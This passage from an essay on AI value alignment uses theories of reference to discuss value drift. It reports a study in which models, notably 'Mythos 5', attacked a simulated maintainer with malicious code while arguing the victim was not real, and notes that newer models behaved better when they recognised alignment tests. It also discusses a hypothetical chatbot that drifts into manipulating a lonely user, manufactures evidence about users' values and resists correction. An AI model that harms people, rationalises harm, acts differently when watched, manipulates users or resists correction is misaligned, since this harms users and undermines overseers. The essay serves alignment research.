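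In other runs, the model considered the danger but found reasons to dismiss it. Mythos 5 noticed that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every type favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence had not changed.

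Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though their evidence for the cause is indirect. If they are right, the failure is hard to classify as one of either concept or motive. Someone who attacks what they believe is a character in a simulation may care a good deal about not harming real people. Their mistake is about the facts, but they make it because they want to continue. Arguing that the target isn't real might even suggest that harm had *some* influence on Mythos 5, since a system that gave harm no weight would have no need to conclude that no real people were involved. Or the model may only have been checking whether the rules of the exercise allowed the attack.

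### Why behaviour may not decide

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios in which the models could attack people unconnected to their task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% of runs or less, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, which never did.

Those two models had the same perfect score, but their written reasoning was different. Opus 5.5's main reason for not attacking was that an attack would be harmful or outside the scope of its task, while GPT-5.5's was that an attack would run into practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might well behave differently if those obstacles disappeared, and its score would not show this.

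Opus 5.5's score is hard to interpret too, because the newer Claude models often recognised that the scenarios were alignment tests, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved better because their values had improved or because they suspected they were being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists awareness of testing among the issues with fixed tests. The company also monitors its models during training and use and has auditors try to provoke failures. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do to real people.

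*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes much the same difficulty in telling whether a model is deliberately deceiving someone. In one example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We can learn more by changing the situation. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation becomes more likely.

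Researchers can do this much more thoroughly with a language model than with a dog, because they can replay the same situation many times, changing one detail at a time. For the screening system, they could rewrite a harmful message in a friendly tone, or keep the wording and change who receives it. The system would probably be relying on a surface feature if its verdict depended on the wording, and would have a broader concept if the verdict depended on what happened to the reader. The control experiment with insecure code worked similarly.

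But such experiments assume that changing the situation leaves everything else the same, which is often false. Smith and colleagues point out that models readily play roles, so a model that lies or resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario may just be following the story. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a model contradicts something it said elsewhere, it may be lying, or it may be honestly reporting a belief it has only in the new context. For example, Mythos 5's answer to a direct question might not reflect what it believed in the middle of its task.

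A model's behaviour, like a person's, depends on its beliefs as well as its motives. A model that attacks the maintainer might be indifferent to harm, or it might believe the maintainer doesn't exist. Asking the model which is true may not settle the question, because its answer is also behaviour and may come from a different part of its training than the attack did.

A model's written reasoning helps, as it did with GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, but is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and the interpretability team is working more on reading models' internal activity directly. Such readings could help settle whether Mythos 5 registered the harm during its attacks or only when the researchers asked.

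Either finding would depend on already knowing that some internal signal was about harm, rather than about what people disapprove of or what a test is likely to penalise. More experiments could show what activates the signal and what effects it has in the network, which is most of what a descriptivist would want to know. An externalist would also need to know the signal's history, because two models could pass every test in the same way, with the same signal active at the same moments, even if only one of them had learned from people who were talking about harm.

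## What does each theory imply about value drift and about teaching values?

A signal's history continues after a company releases a model, because companies keep training the models they sell. Suppose the company's chatbot uses one concept of harm to decide which messages it may send. In March it refuses to tell the lonely man, "If you log off now, I'll have nobody to talk to," because that would manipulate him by playing on his guilt. Over the summer the company trains the chatbot further on users' ratings, which are high for messages that make users feel needed. By September it sends him a message like that every evening, and if the staff ask, it says these messages are harmless.

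This is value drift, a change in what an AI effectively pursues, over time or under further training. The chatbot may still have the concept of harm but now wrongly believe that manipulation harms nobody. It may instead have a different concept, such as one that covers only damage its victims notice, in which case its answer is true but isn't about harm. Or it may have a different motive, so that it knows as well as it did in March that the messages harm the man but now cares more about ratings.

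The remedy depends on why the chatbot says he came to no harm. If it has a false belief about what happened to him, his sister's account of the past year might correct it. If it has the narrower concept of harm, it could accept her whole account and still say he was not harmed, which would be true in its sense of the word. If it has a different motive, her account would not help, because the problem was not a lack of information.

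Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses the frog that snaps at metal balls to suggest a way to tell a mistake from a different concept. If the frog moved to another pond whenever balls outnumbered flies, it would be more plausible that its brain state had been about flies. Similarly, if the chatbot learned that its most devoted users had lost their friends and began looking for what it had missed, it would be more plausible that it still had a concept of harm.

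### Has the concept changed?

For a descriptivist, the answer depends on how much of the chatbot's description of harm the training has changed. Suppose the description consists of ten connections, including that harm makes people's lives go worse, that it gives them reason to complain, and that deception is a typical example. In March, harm fits all ten, while a rival property, damage that the victim notices, fits four. Each round of training then changes one of the other six so that the rival fits it and harm doesn't.

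After two rounds, harm still fits better, by eight connections to six, so the chatbot's answer is a mistake. After three rounds the two fit equally well, and after four the rival fits better, by eight to six, so the same answer is correct. The chatbot might send the same messages after the second round as after the fourth. Real connections wouldn't all count equally, but any theory on which the best fit determines reference will have a tipping point like this.

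An externalist who traces words back to their origins would say that the chatbot has a false belief, however many connections have changed, because it inherited "harmful" from human text and a summer of ratings doesn't undo that. Teleosemantics, which explains content by what selection favoured, gives a less certain answer. The ratings selected for a state that goes with users' displeasure, so the answer depends on how much weight recent selection has relative to earlier selection.

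We can't tell from any of these theories whether the chatbot's motive has changed, because what a concept refers to doesn't determine what an AI wants. Expressivism is more helpful here because it treats a change of moral judgement as a change of motive. If calling something wrong expresses disapproval, then a chatbot that sincerely stops calling manipulation wrong has changed its attitude.

### Madagascar

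Externalism also allows reference to change. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that the referent of "Madagascar" had changed without anyone intending it. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) gives a slightly simplified version of the story. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picked up the name from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but he came to believe that Madagascar was an island, and his *Travels* spread the mistake. Mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labeled it "Madagascar". Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, came across a large island roughly where the maps showed one and took it to be Madagascar.

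Everyone in this chain intended to keep the name's reference, unlike the owner who named an aardvark "Napoleon". The simplest causal theory therefore implies that "Madagascar" still names part of the mainland, but it now names the island.

Descriptivists can easily explain the change by saying that people came to associate the name with a great island. Noonan concludes in *The Problem of Reference Change* that their opponents have no obvious solution. Kripke suggested that a habit of using the name for the island grew strong enough to override the intention to follow earlier speakers. Michael Dummett had complained that the causal theory becomes trivial if it amounts only to the claim that reference survives when each speaker *succeeds* in preserving it.

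Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source became the island. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, emphasises that people attach a name to its bearer whenever they encounter the bearer, not only when they first name it. Later encounters with the island could then outweigh the original naming.

Under both proposals, the chatbot's concept can drift, but one summer may not be long enough for that to happen. The chatbot's information about harm comes mostly from an enormous amount of human text, and the ratings add relatively little. If the ratings did most to shape the internal state that determines which messages the chatbot sends, the balance could be different for that state.

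Michaelson thinks later events can settle whether an odd use of a name was a mistake or the start of a new practice. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first scat music partly because other singers took up the style. Likewise, Dias's use of "Madagascar" began a new practice because people went on using the name for that island. Applied to value concepts, this view implies that the chatbot's answer in September is a mistake if the staff correct it, but may begin a new practice if people accept it and act on it. An AI that resisted correction for long enough could then make its own earlier answers true. That is a good reason to doubt that the view applies to value concepts, and Michaelson points out that someone could accept it for names and reject it for other terms.

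Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that no name changed its referent, because people had created a new name. The chatbot might similarly have kept its old concept, which it uses to predict what people write about harm, and acquired a second one that controls its messages. If so, the company could try to reconnect the old concept to the chatbot's messages instead of teaching it again.

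Human usage could drift too. If millions of people talked to such chatbots, the ordinary meaning of "harmful" might gradually stop including manipulation. The staff and the chatbot would then both be right, in the new sense of the word, to call the messages "harmless", but the man would still have lost his friends. So keeping an AI's use of words in line with ours doesn't protect us if the AI can change what our words mean.

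### Whatever is good, or these good things

In *Madagascar revisited* (2014), Burgess explains the difference between "Madagascar" and "Gödel" by distinguishing *de re* from *de dicto* beliefs and intentions. Someone who wants to meet the mayor *de dicto* wants to meet whoever is mayor, while someone who wants it *de re* wants to meet a particular woman who happens to be mayor, and would still want to meet her if she lost the next election.

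A chatbot's goal could likewise be whatever is good for its users, or it could be the particular things its developers now think are good, such as users seeing their friends, keeping their savings and hearing the truth. The second goal has some protection against drift in the concept "good". Even if training makes the chatbot apply "good" to whatever users rate highly, its goal still includes a lonely user seeing his friends. But if the developers left something off the list, this goal gives the chatbot no reason to add it. The chatbot's concept of a friend could also drift until it included chatbots.

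The first chatbot has some protection against false beliefs about what is good. If it discovers that slow isolation harms people, it will behave differently without needing a new goal. Petersen discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. As it learns more about the person who wrote them, it revises its guesses about the values while keeping the same goal. People may be similar. We could say that Scrooge replaced the goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and learned what would make him happy.

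This kind of goal is vulnerable to drift in the concept of good, and also to tampering with the evidence. Petersen describes "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking: we change what we want to suit what we can get, as when we decide that grapes out of reach are probably sour. Bostrom's more formal design considers many candidate sets of values, *U*ᵢ, and scores a possible future *w* as

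*Û*(*w*) = Σᵢ *U*ᵢ(*w*) · P(*U*ᵢ is correct | *w*)

Suppose the chatbot assigns 80% probability to one candidate, that users' free choices matter, and 20% to another, that only their satisfaction matters. It can be honest with users, or persuade them to say that satisfaction is all they want, which would be evidence for the second candidate.

| Plan | Score if free choice matters | Score if only satisfaction matters | Probability, in that future, that free choice matters | *Û* |
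|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Persuade the users | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The chatbot will persuade users. If it judged both plans by its present probabilities, persuasion would score only 0.26 and it would choose the honest plan. But it also has to learn from what users tell it later, so it needs to distinguish evidence it has found from evidence it has manufactured. Petersen reports that Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proved that a related design has this incentive to manufacture evidence. They proposed a fix but questioned how generally it would work.

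Petersen also considers an AI whose beliefs can change its goals and whose goals guide which beliefs it seeks. He says overall coherence should settle conflicts between them, starting from the goals the AI already has. People often settle such conflicts this way, but it does little to prevent drift. A chatbot that stopped objecting to manipulation and also stopped believing that isolation hurts people might still be perfectly coherent.

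It seems safer to give an AI both kinds of want. If its current idea of what is good for the man requires it to keep him from his sister, its separate wish for him to see her gives it a reason to stop and ask. The forum post *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* points out that copying human wants directly raises another difficulty, because some of them refer to whoever has them. An AI that copied the man's wish to keep *himself* safe might end up wanting to protect itself.

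### Telling an AI what people mean

Perhaps the company could simply instruct the chatbot to avoid harm, in the sense people give the word. A model that predicts human text well must already have a lot of information about what people mean. This method assumes either that the model's word "harm" has inherited its reference from that text, or that the model has learned enough of harm's connections that harm is what best fits the model's description. It also assumes that the instruction will make this concept guide what the model does.

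*The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) argues that robust alignment is impossible without language, because shared aims are not enough. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but they will probably lose unless they can communicate. Language can convey aims in as much detail as we like, whereas many different aims could explain the same behaviour.

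LaCroix doubts that this helps with language models, whose outputs he considers literally meaningless. But he allows that a purely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some of these problems. Models have a good deal of functional understanding. For example, Mythos 5's verdict on its attack changed with the facts.

Two speakers may use the same word for different concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Quine's version of the qua problem as its main example. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit and can't tell whether the word means a rabbit or an undetached part of one. A more ordinary example is a young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one, even after watching an adult pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult could agree that everyone should get a fair share and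 still disagree about which glass to choose. The remedy is for people and AI to keep talking and correct misunderstandings, as people do with one another.

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) objects that even a clear principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't determine what to do in every case. When people compare two answers from a model, the stated principles may all support the same answer, support different ones, or support neither. Razeghi cites work by Buyl and colleagues in which the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a large share of the comparisons, so somebody had to use their own judgement to decide.

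This is a serious objection to relying on a list of principles, but not to the claim that "harm" refers to something. Judges can disagree about whether a driver was negligent without doubting that "negligent" has a meaning. Similarly, people can instruct an AI on what to consider and still leave it to work out the hard cases.

The phrase "in the sense in which people use the word" is also ambiguous. If it means whatever people *come* to mean, the chatbot could change its instructions by changing how people talk. Specifying "as people used the word in 2026" would prevent this. Externalists would say that this loses little, because the word in 2026 already covered harms that nobody had discovered. But if simple descriptivism is right, the dated wording would also lock in the errors in the 2026 description.

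### Working out concepts and values together

Other methods infer what people want from what they do. An observer who sees someone standing in a bicycle lane might conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them, when they simply haven't noticed the lane. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, therefore infer a person's values, *R*, together with the simplified picture of the world that the person is using, *T̃*. Given observed behaviour ζ,

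P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) · P(*R*, *T̃*)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that looks closed but is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. Suppose we initially think she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know that the building is unlocked. Her choice rules out only one of the four combinations, that she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it, so the chance that she prefers the bakery is still one in three. If she later goes to the bakery on a day when the way is visibly open, we can conclude that she prefers the bakery and didn't know the building was unlocked. An observer who had assumed that she knew would have been certain on the first day that she preferred the restaurant.

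The researchers tested the method on mazes containing blocks with "notches", pale squares that people can walk through but often overlook. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred a pink goal but ignored the notches, so it could reach that goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method gave the right answer. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% judged the walker's preference correctly in this case, and at least 98% did so in each of the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's.

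These correlations rest on only four cases. The participants also knew from the instructions that notches are easy to miss and that people always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So neither they nor the model had to discover which concept a walker might lack. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple model would be inadequate outside the laboratory, where there are countless concepts to consider.

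They also give a limit on how much worse an AI could perform by ignoring people's simplified pictures. The gap is at most

[γ · |*R*|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²] · max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁

where |*R*|ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, the last factor measures how far the person's picture departs from the true workings of the world, *T*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases γ/(1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. This is a worst case, but it shows why the error could matter much more to an AI that plans far ahead.

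The method offers a better interpretation of the summer's ratings. Users may have liked the chatbot's messages because they didn't notice the manipulation, and a learner that doesn't account for this possibility will infer that they don't mind being manipulated. But a learner can account for it only if the learner itself has the concept of manipulation. A chatbot that had lost the concept could not detect that its users weren't applying it. The staff might detect this loss by comparing the chatbot's conclusions with those of the March version.

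### From known values to unknown ones

Nobody can demonstrate an attitude to every possible outcome. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), the example is a scorpion in the bedroom. We can be confident that a stranger wouldn't want one there, although we have never seen the stranger meet a scorpion, because we know that people value their health. An AI could similarly infer unfamiliar values from familiar ones. The proposed formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

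*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of some other outcome *x*ᵢ. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. If she believes a vaccine will reduce her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccine's impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0.

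This structure could help to correct drift. Even if the chatbot no longer treated manipulation as bad in itself, it could infer that people oppose manipulation that makes them lose their friends. It couldn't infer that many people would object to manipulation that left them better off, because that objection is part of *r*(*o*). So the method reduces the number of values an AI has to learn directly, but it doesn't supply the basic ones. It also assumes that the AI's concepts and the person's refer to the same outcomes.

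De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is safe, helping them may harm them. But an AI that always acted on what people would want if they knew better could override almost anyone. An AI could at least tell the smoker about the risks first, and the chatbot could tell its users what its messages were doing.

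### Extending and revising concepts

Concept extrapolation starts from the fact that features that used to occur together can later occur separately. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The AI should instead extend the concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

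This treats nearly every concept as a bundle of correlated features, much as cluster descriptivism does. An externalist could object that the heart stopping was only ever a sign of death, not death itself. The disagreement affects what an AI should preserve. In older cases, people harmed by advice usually complained, but the lonely man doesn't, because the messages make him feel needed. The AI has to decide whether to identify harm by complaints or by damage to people's lives, and the phrase "as much of its meaning as possible" doesn't settle that. If it noticed that the two no longer occur together, it could ask which to use, but it would have to ask someone other than the man.

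Franklin and colleagues think an AI also needs continual retraining. Spizzirri considers this an improvement, but says ordinary retraining only replaces one fixed picture of human values with a newer one. Even a constantly updated model may still pursue the same fixed target. He thinks an AI must also be able to revise the concepts it uses to interpret values. It could then notice, for example, if "transparency" split into two concepts, as "consent" did, with one about giving clear explanations and the other about giving faithful ones.

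An obvious objection to continual revision is that it is how the chatbot went wrong. Spizzirri accepts that an open process could drift or be manipulated, and that the system monitoring it could become rigid. He replies that people could observe the process and intervene, as parents and psychologists do with children. The comparison is not very reassuring, because some models recognise when researchers are testing them, and because children start out sharing far more of our concepts than models do.

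Recording the reasons for difficult judgements, as courts do and Razeghi proposes, would make revisions easier to check. The staff would also have to read the messages the chatbot writes, because it could pass a test on old pairs of answers and still manipulate people in new ways that those pairs don't include.

### Reference and correction

Giving an AI a stable concept of harm is not enough to make any of these methods safe. A chatbot's word "harm" could refer to harm throughout the year while the chatbot still misjudged manipulation, just as Putnam could refer to elms and still misidentify one. Or its judgments could be correct but fail to guide its actions. Mythos 5 attacked despite its stated verdict, so knowing what its word "harm" referred to would not have protected anyone.

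A change in reference need not be a disaster, however. The name "Madagascar" is just as useful to sailors even though it once referred to part of the mainland. Rane and colleagues (2024) mention that "atom" comes from a word for indivisible and "planet" from a word for wanderer, and physicists and astronomers corrected their theories while keeping the words. An AI whose word "harmful" means only what the staff disapprove of could still be fairly safe, if the staff find out what is happening to users and the AI lets them change its behaviour. It may well be safer than an AI whose word refers perfectly to harm but which is sure of its mistaken judgements and resists correction.

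To correct the chatbot, the staff need evidence it doesn't control, such as conversations with the man's sister. They also need to act before it changes their own understanding of manipulation. If its concept of *correction* has also drifted, so that it counts any reply from the staff as approval, they may have to restore an earlier version of the model instead of arguing with it.

The table gives each theory's predictions about the chatbot in September, assuming it sincerely believes its answer. Expressivism is applied to the chatbot's use of "wrong", and the other theories are applied to its use of "harmful".

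| Theory | Is it mistaken about the messages? | What could change its concept? | Which teaching should help most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptivism | yes, until another property fits its description better | changes to enough of the concept's connections | varied text and reasoning that supply many connections |
| Simple causal theory | yes, if it inherited the word from human text | a deliberate new use | learning words from people who use them of harm |
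| Evans and Devitt | yes, while older sources outweigh the ratings | a new dominant source, or many new encounters | labels based on what happened to users |
| Michaelson's view, extended to concepts | yes, if people go on to correct it | later use that becomes established | early correction |
| Teleosemantics | perhaps not, if recent rewards count most | training that rewards something else | rewards that depend on users' actual welfare |
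| Expressivism | we disagree with it, if "wrong" guides what it does | "wrong" losing its role in guiding action | reasons that change its attitudes as well as its answers |
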